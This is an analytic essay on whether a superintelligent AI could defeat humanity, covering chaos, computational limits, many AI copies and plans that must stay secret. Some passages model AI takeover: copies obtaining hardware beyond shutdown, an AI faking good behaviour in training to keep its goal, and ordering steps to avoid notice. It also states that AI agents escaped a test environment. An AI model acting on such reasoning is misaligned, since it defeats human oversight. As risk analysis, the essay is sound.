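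Suppose the full correlation is 0.5 and the adults in a study have only 0.3 of the full spread. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.7725, which is about 0.88. Dividing gives r′ ≈ 0.17. In the full range, differences in intelligence would account for 25% of the variation in power (the square of 0.5). In the study they would account for about 3%, so the researchers might reasonably conclude that intelligence has little effect on power.

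This makes Grace's examples much weaker, because Mensa could be unimportant even if a much wider gap in intelligence would be decisive.

However, the formula starts from the full correlation, which is what people disagree about. If that correlation were only 0.17, the correlation found in the same study would be about 0.05. So we should expect a weak relationship among adults whether the full relationship is strong or weak. The formula also assumes that each extra step in intelligence adds the same amount of power all the way up, which Hanania denies. Similarly, being tall helps in basketball, but we can't infer from that how someone four metres tall would play.

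Grace also doubts that adults are so alike. On the usual chess rating scale, she puts the best human players about 2,000 points above the worst. Estimates of the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points. Human players therefore span a large part of the scale, and AI took decades to cross that range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

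Chess exaggerates the point, though, because most of the difference between a beginner and a champion comes from years of practice. Two people of equal intelligence can be 1,500 points apart if only one of them has trained. Differences in chess skill are therefore probably wider than differences in intelligence. We can't measure *u* because no scale of intelligence covers mice, people and future machines, so the value of 0.3 is only an illustration.

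### Brains or shared culture

The gap in intelligence between humans and other apes is wide enough to avoid the problem of a narrow range. Humans dominate the other apes completely, which seems to show what a large advantage in intelligence can do. But humans also have knowledge that other people collected over thousands of years, and an ape has almost none.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* in which they gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not yet learned very much from others. Some of the tests were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, telling which of two amounts was larger, or working out from a noise which cup had something in it. The others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a gesture, or learning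 how to get a reward out of a container by watching somebody else do it.

| | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests, although a child's brain at that age is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. The chimpanzees were better at using a tool. The children did much better on the social tests, especially at copying a solution they had seen. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, and that these skills, rather than greater general intelligence, set young children apart.

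The experimenters were human, which may have made the social tests harder for the apes. People had also been talking to the children and showing them things for two years. And two-year-olds are far from mature, so the experiment can't show that an adult human raised in isolation would reason like a chimpanzee. Still, the result poses a problem for the view that minds differ mainly in how much general intelligence they have. If that were true, the children should have done better on both kinds of test.

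It also changes the comparison between adults and toddlers. Hinton's three-year-olds are only slightly older than the children in this experiment, who did about as well as chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Adults can outwit three-year-olds partly because adult brains are more developed, but a lot of the difference comes from decades of learning what other people had already worked out.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people aren't clever enough to survive in most places by working things out for themselves. They depend on techniques that built up over many generations, often without anybody understanding why they work. One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860 and 1861. On the way back they ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The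 Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a fern that destroys vitamin B1 in the body unless it is prepared correctly. The explorers made flour from nardoo but left out some of the steps, and they grew weaker even though they ate large amounts. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha and could think about the problem for weeks with their lives at stake, but they lacked a recipe. Henrich argues that a society's stock of recipes depends on how many people it has and how well they are connected. A rough calculation shows why size would matter. If one person in a thousand makes a useful improvement in their lifetime, a group of a hundred gets one improvement every ten generations and could easily forget it before the next. A million people in contact with each other get a thousand per generation.

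Grace makes the same argument with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has far more power, and nearly all of it comes from other people's intelligence. If individual brainpower made humans dominant, Alice should do better than she does. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas has the same weakness, because farming and guns came long after modern brains.

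Intelligence still explains why humans could build up culture. Apes learn some things from each other, but they have never developed anything like farming. So the comparison with apes supports a weaker version of premise 2, in which intelligence brings power when many minds combine their discoveries over a long time.

### What an AI gets from human writing

If shared knowledge is the main source of human power, an AI that has read most of what people have written starts with much of that knowledge. It is more like Bob than like Alice, and may be better off than Bob, who has read almost none of the books his society depends on. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would beat humans both at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with each other, so she thinks the argument from culture may leave AI in a stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence does.

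An AI can't learn everything by reading. The Yandruwandha taught their method for preparing nardoo by showing it to people, so an AI trained in 1860 would have found no book that explained it. Many modern skills are also not written down. Grace points out that a factory contains the ideas of the people who built it, and even the owner may have no written record of them. An AI could eventually learn such things by working in factories, but only if people let it.

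Permission matters in other ways too. Bob's power comes from shared knowledge, but also from a bank account, legal rights and people who will do business with him. An AI might know everything a company director knows and still be unable to sign a contract. Grace notes that AI systems may not receive wages, since they don't need to be paid to work, so the money they earn would go to their owners.

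Grace also argues that being somewhat cleverer than any human wouldn't give an AI much better technology than humans have. Someone twice as clever as everyone else can afford more phones, but not a phone that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a single AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann to produce better weapons than a project of that size.

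This objection is strong against stories in which one AI suddenly out-invents the world, but much weaker against a large number of AIs. If a hundred thousand people can do what no individual can, a hundred thousand AIs might be able to do it too, and they could probably share what they learned much faster than people can.

### Winning by numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built an argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He set superintelligence aside and asked what would happen if AIs were only about as capable as people. In outline, the argument goes like this:

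1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
2. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can therefore use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies could earn money, break into computer systems, do research and recruit human allies, as people can.
4. If they worked together against humanity, they could acquire computers of their own in places where people couldn't easily shut them down, and grow from there.
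5. A hostile population of that size would threaten civilisation even if none of its members was a genius.

Karnofsky estimated that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year. To illustrate the method with round numbers, suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. It could instead run 317 million copies for one year, about one for every twenty-five people alive.

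His figure is now a historical estimate, based on a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. It also depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needs ten times as much, the number of copies falls to 32 million. Current models solve harder problems when they have more computing power to think with, so a developer has to choose between running many copies and running fewer that think harder.

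*AI 2027*, the forecast that Pinker criticises, gives a more recent projection. In its fictional scenario, a leading company runs 300,000 copies of its best model in September 2027, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. That is equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed, roughly a twentieth of Karnofsky's number. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Karnofsky assumed that the developer would use all the computing power from training to run copies. But even 15 million full-time researchers would be more than the world employs today.

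The copies in *AI 2027* also depend on speed, which some of Hanania's readers thought was a power in itself. One of them bet that anyone could take over the world if they had twenty minutes to think for every second that passed. The extra time would help in an argument or a negotiation, where the other person has to reply on the spot, but it wouldn't shorten physical delays such as waiting for a delivery of steel. Another reader stressed that an AI could persuade ten thousand people at the same time. No human can do this, so people have never had to defend against it.

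Karnofsky's argument is more persuasive than the comparison with toddlers in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a gap in intelligence that nobody has ever observed. People already know what a few million capable humans can do when they work together. But power also depends on wealth, equipment and organisation, so a large population isn't automatically powerful. India has about four times as many people as the United States but less military and economic power.

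The copies might be better organised than any country if they all wanted the same thing. They would also share the same blind spots, so a trick that fooled one could fool most of the others, much as the ring attack repeatedly beat KataGo. Most of the copies would be busy with other work, and Grace points out that their power would depend on how much of their thinking goes into gaining it, rather than into the accounting or programming that people have asked them to do. She thinks that AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could.

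Fifteen million fast researchers fall between these extremes, much closer to the lower one. Their position would depend heavily on who controlled the computers. While the copies run in their developer's data centres, people can count them, read what they write to each other, and cut the power. Karnofsky's fourth step therefore carries most of the risk, since copies that obtained their own hardware could keep working after their makers tried to stop them.

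## What even a very intelligent planner cannot foresee

Fifteen million fast AI researchers would still have to predict the results of their actions. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it, and could calculate the whole future from them. People could never surprise such an opponent. No real machine can do this, because some things are impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor is. Almost everyone accepts that such limits exist, but people disagree about whether they would protect humanity.

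### Small errors that grow

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts soon become large differences in what it does. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by δ, and the error grows at a rate λ, so that after a time *t* it has become δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving δe^(λT) = Δ for T gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster can see:

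T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments extend the horizon only a little, because it depends on the logarithm of δ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ by a thousand, which adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only twice as much. Mathematicians call 1/λ the Lyapunov time. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that meaningful predictions reach no further than two or three Lyapunov times.

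In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger considers a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm wide.

1. The ball arrives very slightly to one side of where the player aimed it.
2. The disc is round, so the ball hits it at a slightly different angle. It bounces off in a direction that is wrong by twice that angle.
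3. The ball then travels at least 5 cm to the next disc, and the error widens along the way. By the time it arrives, the error is at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times what it was before.

An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 5¹² times larger after twelve bounces, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit or miss the next one. Nobody can do much better, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain the more exactly anyone fixes its position. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. A superintelligence with a million times the precision could follow it for eight or nine more.

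The formula can also overestimate how far ahead we can predict. *Predictability* calls it too naive for realistic systems, partly because errors don't grow at a constant rate. For example, the physicist Tim Palmer (2024) says in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that errors in forecasting a large storm system double about every three days. At that rate, measuring a thousand times more precisely should extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or a month. But errors in single clouds double faster than errors in storms, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still.

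Palmer illustrates the result with an argument from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts accurately for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes might add three and a half days, halving them again would add half as much, and so on. The total approaches fourteen days but never passes it, even with an infinitely powerful computer.

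An AI might also overestimate how far ahead it can predict. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors in two weather models a thousand times smaller than usual. The small errors grew quickly in the physics-based model, as they would in the real atmosphere, but not in the AI model, probably because it had been trained on data in which the starting errors were never that small. A planner that relied on such a model would be confident in forecasts that would soon turn out to be wrong.

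The usual reply is that a planner can avoid depending on anything chaotic. Heninger points out that professional pinball players do this. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flipper, so it spends little time among the discs. In the online discussion *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, one commenter says control usually works this way. A planner can also make a chaotic system less chaotic. A pendulum hanging from another pendulum swings unpredictably, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright.

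*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also argues that the argument from chaos would rule out successful human planning. Humans can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they make plans that work and have taken over most of the planet. So chaos would protect humanity from a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all the patterns that make the world predictable, and nobody has shown that they have. This seems right, and the rapid progress of science in 2026 suggests that many patterns were still undiscovered.

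A planner can also act on probabilities. Palmer explains that forecasters run about fifty versions of a forecast from slightly different starting points. If enough of them show a disaster, relief agencies send food and medicine before it happens. An attacker could reason the same way. If one person in a thousand would fall for a particular fraudulent message, someone who sent it to ten thousand people could be more than 99.99% sure of fooling at least one, even if nobody could predict who.

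People are partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments that found chaotic activity in the neurons of sea slugs, lobsters and guinea pigs, and in human brains during epileptic seizures. It is less clear whether a healthy human brain as a whole is chaotic, but where chaos occurs in the brain, errors typically grow within a second. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop behaving like the original. If so, an AI couldn't test speeches on a simulated general and rely on the real general to respond the same way.

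This rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. That starts a chain of events, too subtle for any human to follow, that ends with the AI having the factories it needs to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because the chain would pass through something chaotic long before it reached the factories. But chaos doesn't rule out Hinton's bribe with sweets. An AI can make use of a commuter if it knows only roughly what the commuter wants and that they will be at work on Monday.

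Correcting course is harder than avoiding chaos because it requires continual contact with the system. AI Impacts explains that anyone steering a chaotic system has to notice each deviation and correct it before it grows too large. An AI steering a company or an army this way would need to keep receiving news and sending instructions. People could interrupt it by cutting its connection, and a long series of small interventions would give them more chances to notice the AI.

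### Facts that thinking can't supply

A planner may also fail because it doesn't know something. Pinker points out that an intelligent system can learn many facts about the world only by observation and experiment. That doesn't settle how much observation it needs, and Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that it needs very little.

The story takes place in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and people like Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that carries a message. After about six weeks people have received a single picture, and the next one arrives ten years later. By then scientists have worked out that the pictures show objects in a space with five dimensions, and after a few more pictures they know most of the physics of that space. They conclude that their own universe is a computer simulation,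 and that the aliens who run it aren't very bright.

The people in the simulation think far faster than the aliens. They pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and get an alien to put together the first of their machines. This takes them half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything. The people in the simulation are meant to stand for AI, and the aliens for humanity.

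Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. A single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But the limit is high, because twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

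The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, that most of those bits would be useless. With the lens cap on, a camera with 400 million pixels is no better than a toy one. The first few frames would teach the AI a lot, such as that the world contains solid objects and that they speed up as they fall, but the two-thousandth would add almost nothing.

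The video also lacks the particular facts that the AI needs. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. Their attraction is so weak that in ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre towards the other, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The video would look like evidence against Newton to an observer who had never heard of the Earth. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance in a case that kept out the wind. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took careful observations of Mercury and of starlight during an eclipse.

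titotal also played a trick on the reader. The essay asks people to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and to think how an AI might deduce general relativity from them. Near the end titotal reveals that both pictures came from computer animations, whose programs contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky's exact claim may still be right, because he said only that the AI would consider general relativity. A good enough mathematician could list a thousand possible laws of gravity without watching anything fall. But an engineer has to know which law is true to build something, and that takes an experiment. Even the heroes of Yudkowsky's story rely on experiments, because they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' results than the aliens had.

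That is bad news for humanity, though, because an AI would be in the same position. It could read the results of nearly every published experiment, so it wouldn't have to start from three frames of an apple. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, suggests how much an AI might learn from those results. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and it can now predict the shapes of many others in minutes. It needed the laboratories' results to do this, but most of its predictions required no new experiment.

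Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what powerful AI could do for the world. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would slow it down. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarises the five factors:

- Experiments take time. Cells grow at their own speed.
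- Some problems need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People may resist, or the work may be impossible without them.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Amodei expects AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten years. At that rate, AI would do about ten weeks of human research in a week. MIRI's figure was two hundred years of progress every week, about a thousand times Amodei's rate. Neither figure comes from a measurement, but Amodei's at least allows for the time experiments take.

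One of Amodei's five factors gives much less protection than the others against a hostile AI. People can slow an AI down through laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change, but only if the AI respects these things. Amodei describes an AI that does. In a passage that commenters discuss in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he admits that many things are impossible without breaking laws or harming people, and adds that "an aligned AI would not want to do these things". A hostile AI could skip safety trials, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

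Yudkowsky hasn't become more cautious about this since 2008. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues against this guess using the book's early chapters, which explain why AI models are so hard to control. Developers can read every number inside a model and run it as often as they like, yet they can't predict how it will behave. A genome is also the product of a long process that nobody designed, and scientists can test it only in living cells, which is far slower than running a model. A superintelligence would understand such things better than people do, but a week seems very optimistic.

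The need for experiments is therefore good evidence that an AI could not win suddenly by thought alone, but weaker evidence that humanity would be safe. An AI could wait several years for results, or ask people to do the experiments as part of useful research. Amodei also expects that an intelligent AI would find ways around many of the obstacles over time. Some plans need no new science, because they rely on things people already know how to do.

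### Problems that take too long to solve

Even a planner that knows all the facts may be unable to work out what to do in time. Suppose a driver has to visit thirty towns, including her own, and return home by the shortest route. She has a perfect map, but there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. A computer that checked a billion billion routes every second would need about 140,000 years to check them all, and adding one more town would make the job take thirty times longer.

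A laptop can find the shortest route through thirty towns almost immediately, without checking every route. But every known method that always finds the shortest route becomes hopelessly slow on some large maps. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for all maps, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a much more intelligent planner couldn't find one.

This applies to finding the perfect answer in the worst case, which a planner seldom needs to do. Real maps are usually easier than the hardest ones a mathematician could construct. Programs have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and villages that is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest possible. A difference that small would not make a delivery company lose business or an army lose a war. Grace similarly observes that working out the best possible action in every situation would take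 too much computing, so every real agent, human or machine, uses approximations. To plan better than people, an AI would only need better approximations than theirs.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes another limit, which he calls computational irreducibility. People may know exactly what rules a system follows and still have no faster way to find out what it will do than to apply the rules one step at a time. Like chaos, this prevents a planner from making some exact predictions, but the planner can often manage with rough ones.

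Codes are an important exception, because an approximate answer is worthless. A key with 127 of its 128 digits right doesn't open anything. If each digit is a 0 or a 1, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and the same imaginary computer would need around ten trillion years to try them all. So people can build codes that may hold against any intelligence, provided that the codes have no hidden flaw. But somebody has to know the key, and an AI that couldn't break the code could try to trick that person or get into the computer where they keep the key.

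### Long plans among people

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead someone has to plan. They expected AI to overtake people at programming, hacking and much of science, which produce results that people can judge on their own merits, such as a program that runs. But nobody can be confident that a strategy for leading a company or a country is good until years after the leader has chosen it.

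According to this argument, longer-range predictions take more skill and data, so a cleverer planner's advantage grows at first as the range increases. But the world also becomes less predictable further ahead, because it contains so many people who react to each other. Beyond some point nobody can do better than simple rules of thumb, and a planner of modest ability can follow those as well as a genius. A brilliant fifty-move strategy is useful in chess, where the players control the pieces, but it would fail among people.

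Barak and Edelman therefore think we should imagine a contest between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people with AI tools that handle short tasks, rather than the usual contest between AI and unaided humans. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one run by a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the first would have an overwhelming advantage.

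They also apply the argument to persuasion, saying that anyone who has tried to get a child to part with a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve. This uses the comparison with toddlers to support the opposite conclusion. Both uses fit experience, since adults often fail to argue a child out of a toy but often succeed by offering a biscuit.

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army test scores as evidence that jobs with longer horizons depend less on intelligence. On the army's nine-point scale, doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7, while the heads of large companies averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2. The heads of large companies earned three times as much as the doctors. The figures also fit an explanation from AI Impacts, which is that chief executives need charm and other qualities as well as intelligence. Someone choosing from people who have those qualities will usually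 have to accept a slightly lower test score, even if intelligence is just as useful in the job.

AI Impacts also thinks that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them takes skill. So extra intelligence still helps over longer horizons, though less than over shorter ones. AI Impacts doubts that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

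Replying to a copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* on another forum, a commenter argues that the danger may not depend on brilliant long-term planning. An AI that happened to have a long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, so that its developers wouldn't change the goal. It could then do good work and wait. That plan might last for years, but it is extremely simple and would still work after almost any surprise.

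Progress since 2022 has also tested part of the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests AI agents on tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person an hour about half the time, and tasks that take about fifteen minutes 80% of the time. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Today's strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer.

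A working year has about 250 days, so going from day-long to year-long tasks would take eight more doublings. At the old rate, that would take less than five years, so AI probably won't remain limited to short tasks.

But these measurements are weaker evidence about strategy than they seem, because they measure how much work a task contains, and most of the tasks are programming problems with a clear test of success. An agent can run its program hundreds of times in a day and fix whatever goes wrong. A politician planning to win an election in four years gets very little feedback of that kind, and much of it is misleading. So an AI could manage a year's worth of programming and still be only slightly better than an experienced politician at guessing how a rival party will react. Barak and Edelman's claim about plans among people remains largely untested.

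### Plans that have to stay secret

Being able to try again matters even more than the length of a plan. Like the child's scheme with ten requirements, an AI's plan can fail at any step. If it has ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time, and a single failure ruins it, the plan succeeds only about 35% of the time.

If the planner can retry each step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time, even though the planner is no smarter and each attempt is as likely to fail as before.

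The second figure applies to an AI plotting against humanity only if nobody notices its first attempt, because people who noticed could shut it down before it tried again. The table shows how quickly the advantage of retrying disappears as failures become easier to spot.

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the plan | Chance that a step works, with one retry | Chance that all ten steps work |
|---|---|---|
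| 0% | 99% | 90% |
| 20% | 97.2% | 75% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 57% |
| 100% | 90% | 35% |

*That Alien Message* assumes that the aliens never suspect anything, so the humans can make as many attempts as they like. The story doesn't show that real people would be so unobservant.

Which row is realistic depends on the step. An AI writing a program can test it a thousand times on its own computer without anyone hearing about the failures. Persuasion is riskier, but a person who turns down a strange offer may assume that it came from an ordinary swindler. Taking over a power station or moving large amounts of material is much harder to disguise, and an open attack on humanity could hardly be kept secret. If seven of the ten steps allowed a private retry and the other three allowed none, the plan would succeed about 68% of the time (0.99⁷ × 0.9³).

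A step can succeed and still attract attention. If each of the ten steps had a 5% chance of being noticed, the plan would stay secret to the end only about 60% of the time. The AI would have to make each step look normal as well as succeed, and those aims may conflict. For example, the fastest way to get a thousand computers is probably not the least suspicious way.

MIRI answers that the AI could prepare many attempts at once. If ten separate plans each had a 35% chance of success, and failures went unnoticed, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. But most of the ten would fail, and each failure could reveal the other plans. If one failed plan in five exposed the whole scheme, the chance of getting through all ten without exposure would be about 25%. Running many attempts could then be worse than running one.

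A superintelligence would presumably also make fewer mistakes. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete the ten-step plan about 90% of the time without any retries. With a hundred steps, its chance of success would fall to 37%. So a good planner would look for the shortest plan and put the steps that people might notice as late as possible.

These calculations also assume that the steps are independent, which may be wrong in either direction. If the AI has misunderstood something basic about how people behave, it could fail at several steps for the same reason. But money or access it gains at an early step could make all the later ones easier.

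People may also notice an AI's failed attempt without stopping the AI. People noticed when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but the companies went on building more capable agents. People may blame a failed attempt on a software fault or criminals, or decide that the system is too useful to switch off. The AI can then try again, even though its first attempt was in the news.

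## Arguing that an AI would win without saying how

Critics of the capability claim often ask exactly how a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and advocates answer that a toddler couldn't say how an adult would win either. Some people who accept the conclusion still find this answer too hasty. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that advanced AI would end up in control of events, but criticizes other advocates for only hinting at the reason, as if it were obvious.

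A toddler can be right to expect that an adult will get the biscuits back, even with no idea how. But the toddler expects this because it has happened many times before, and nobody has any experience of a superintelligence.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, and would guess the same move for either player in any given position. He still expects Kasparov to win. This is a real prediction, because a draw or a loss would count against it.

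His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. To be that confident, he has to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city.

These examples give advocates a good reason for not naming the AI's moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website about AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did. If an AI is much more intelligent than the argument's advocates and critics, neither group can be expected to know its best plan, so their failure to describe one is only weak evidence that none exists.

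But it isn't evidence that a plan does exist. Yudkowsky's conditions leave out the need for a road to the airport, which passengers take for granted. If a flood has closed every road, the friend won't get there, however well they plan.

A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* says there is nothing mysterious about such predictions, because they work for a thermostat too. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict how warm the room will be without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. But the prediction would be wrong if the boiler were too small for a very cold night. We can predict the result without knowing the steps only if we know what the system can achieve in the conditions it will face.

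### Why one detailed story proves little

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an AI called Sable. It spreads a disease that seems mild, and people then need an AI's help to treat the later effects. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the scenario because it was plausible and easy to write. They add that any particular guess about the path to disaster will probably be wrong.

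Probability theory supports them. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, state the conjunction rule, which is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A story with ten details, each 80% likely if the earlier ones come true, has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of being entirely true. The claim that an AI would win somehow covers every story in which it wins, so it is at least as likely as any one of them. Showing that one detail of Sable's plan is unrealistic therefore does little to weaken the general claim.

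People often find the detailed version more convincing, though. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion probably made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

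Yudkowsky discusses this experiment in *Burdensome Details*, where he advises people to feel every added detail as a burden and ask how anyone could know it. The same advice applies to the story of Sable. He and Soares say that the danger feels much more real to some people after they vividly imagine one path to ruin. That is a good reason to write a story, but the feeling isn't evidence that the danger is real.

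A hundred different stories with the same ending would be better evidence than one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they had no room for that many, but they argue that an outcome is easy to predict when almost every path leads to it. They sketch three other ways the story could start. In one, a breakthrough lets AI learn far more efficiently. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI improves gradually, with no breakthrough, until the AIs could push people aside by working together.

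These three beginnings are different ways for a dangerous AI to come into existence. The capability claim depends instead on there being many different ways for the AI to win once it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares say they tried to show that Sable has plenty of options, but the three beginnings don't establish that.

### No record of wins

Kasparov had beaten strong grandmasters for years when Yudkowsky wrote about him. The commenter with the thermostat also says that we can rely on Kasparov's track record despite knowing almost nothing about how he wins. But that record comes from the game we are predicting, with the same rules and pieces. No AI has a record of destroying civilisations, and an AI's record at other tasks may be a poor guide, just as we can't judge from a chess engine's ordinary games how well it would play without its queen.

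Advocates can fairly reply that nobody could have such a record, because no one would survive the first success to record it. This explains why the evidence is missing, but we still have to judge the argument without it.

*Deadly by Default*, an introduction to AI risk by a MIRI employee, instead offers the general rule that smarter opponents don't lose to dumber ones when the gap is big enough. It says that clever people do sometimes lose, but only to people who are nearly as clever, and that beetles could never overthrow humans, even by conspiring together.

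That is true, but it shows only that beetles can't defeat humans, not that humans can do whatever they like to beetles. Humans can't do whatever they like to malaria mosquitoes, for example. The essay also says that nobody wins against an entity "ten times smarter", but that phrase means little without a scale of intelligence.

Advocates who have no record to cite may say instead that a superintelligence would find a way. But people can say this about any goal. Mathematicians proved more than two thousand years ago that the square root of two can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers, yet someone could still say that a superintelligence would find a way and that we aren't clever enough to see how. Because people can defend a false claim this way as easily as a true one, the reply doesn't help us tell which kind of claim we have.

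### A game that nobody can force a win in

Noughts and crosses shows how a weaker player can be safe from a stronger one. Suppose a superintelligence plays crosses and moves first, against a child who has learned what to do:

1. The AI takes a corner, and the child takes the centre.
2. The AI takes the opposite corner, hoping that the child will take one of the two remaining corners. If the child did, the AI could soon threaten two lines at once and win.
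3. The child takes a side square instead. This makes a line of two noughts, so the AI has to block it.
4. From then on, the child blocks every line of two crosses, and the game ends in a draw.

The child has an answer to every other opening as well. There are only 255,168 possible games, and a computer can check that the second player never has to lose. More intelligence wouldn't help the AI, because there is no winning strategy for it to find, and it could win only if the child made a mistake.

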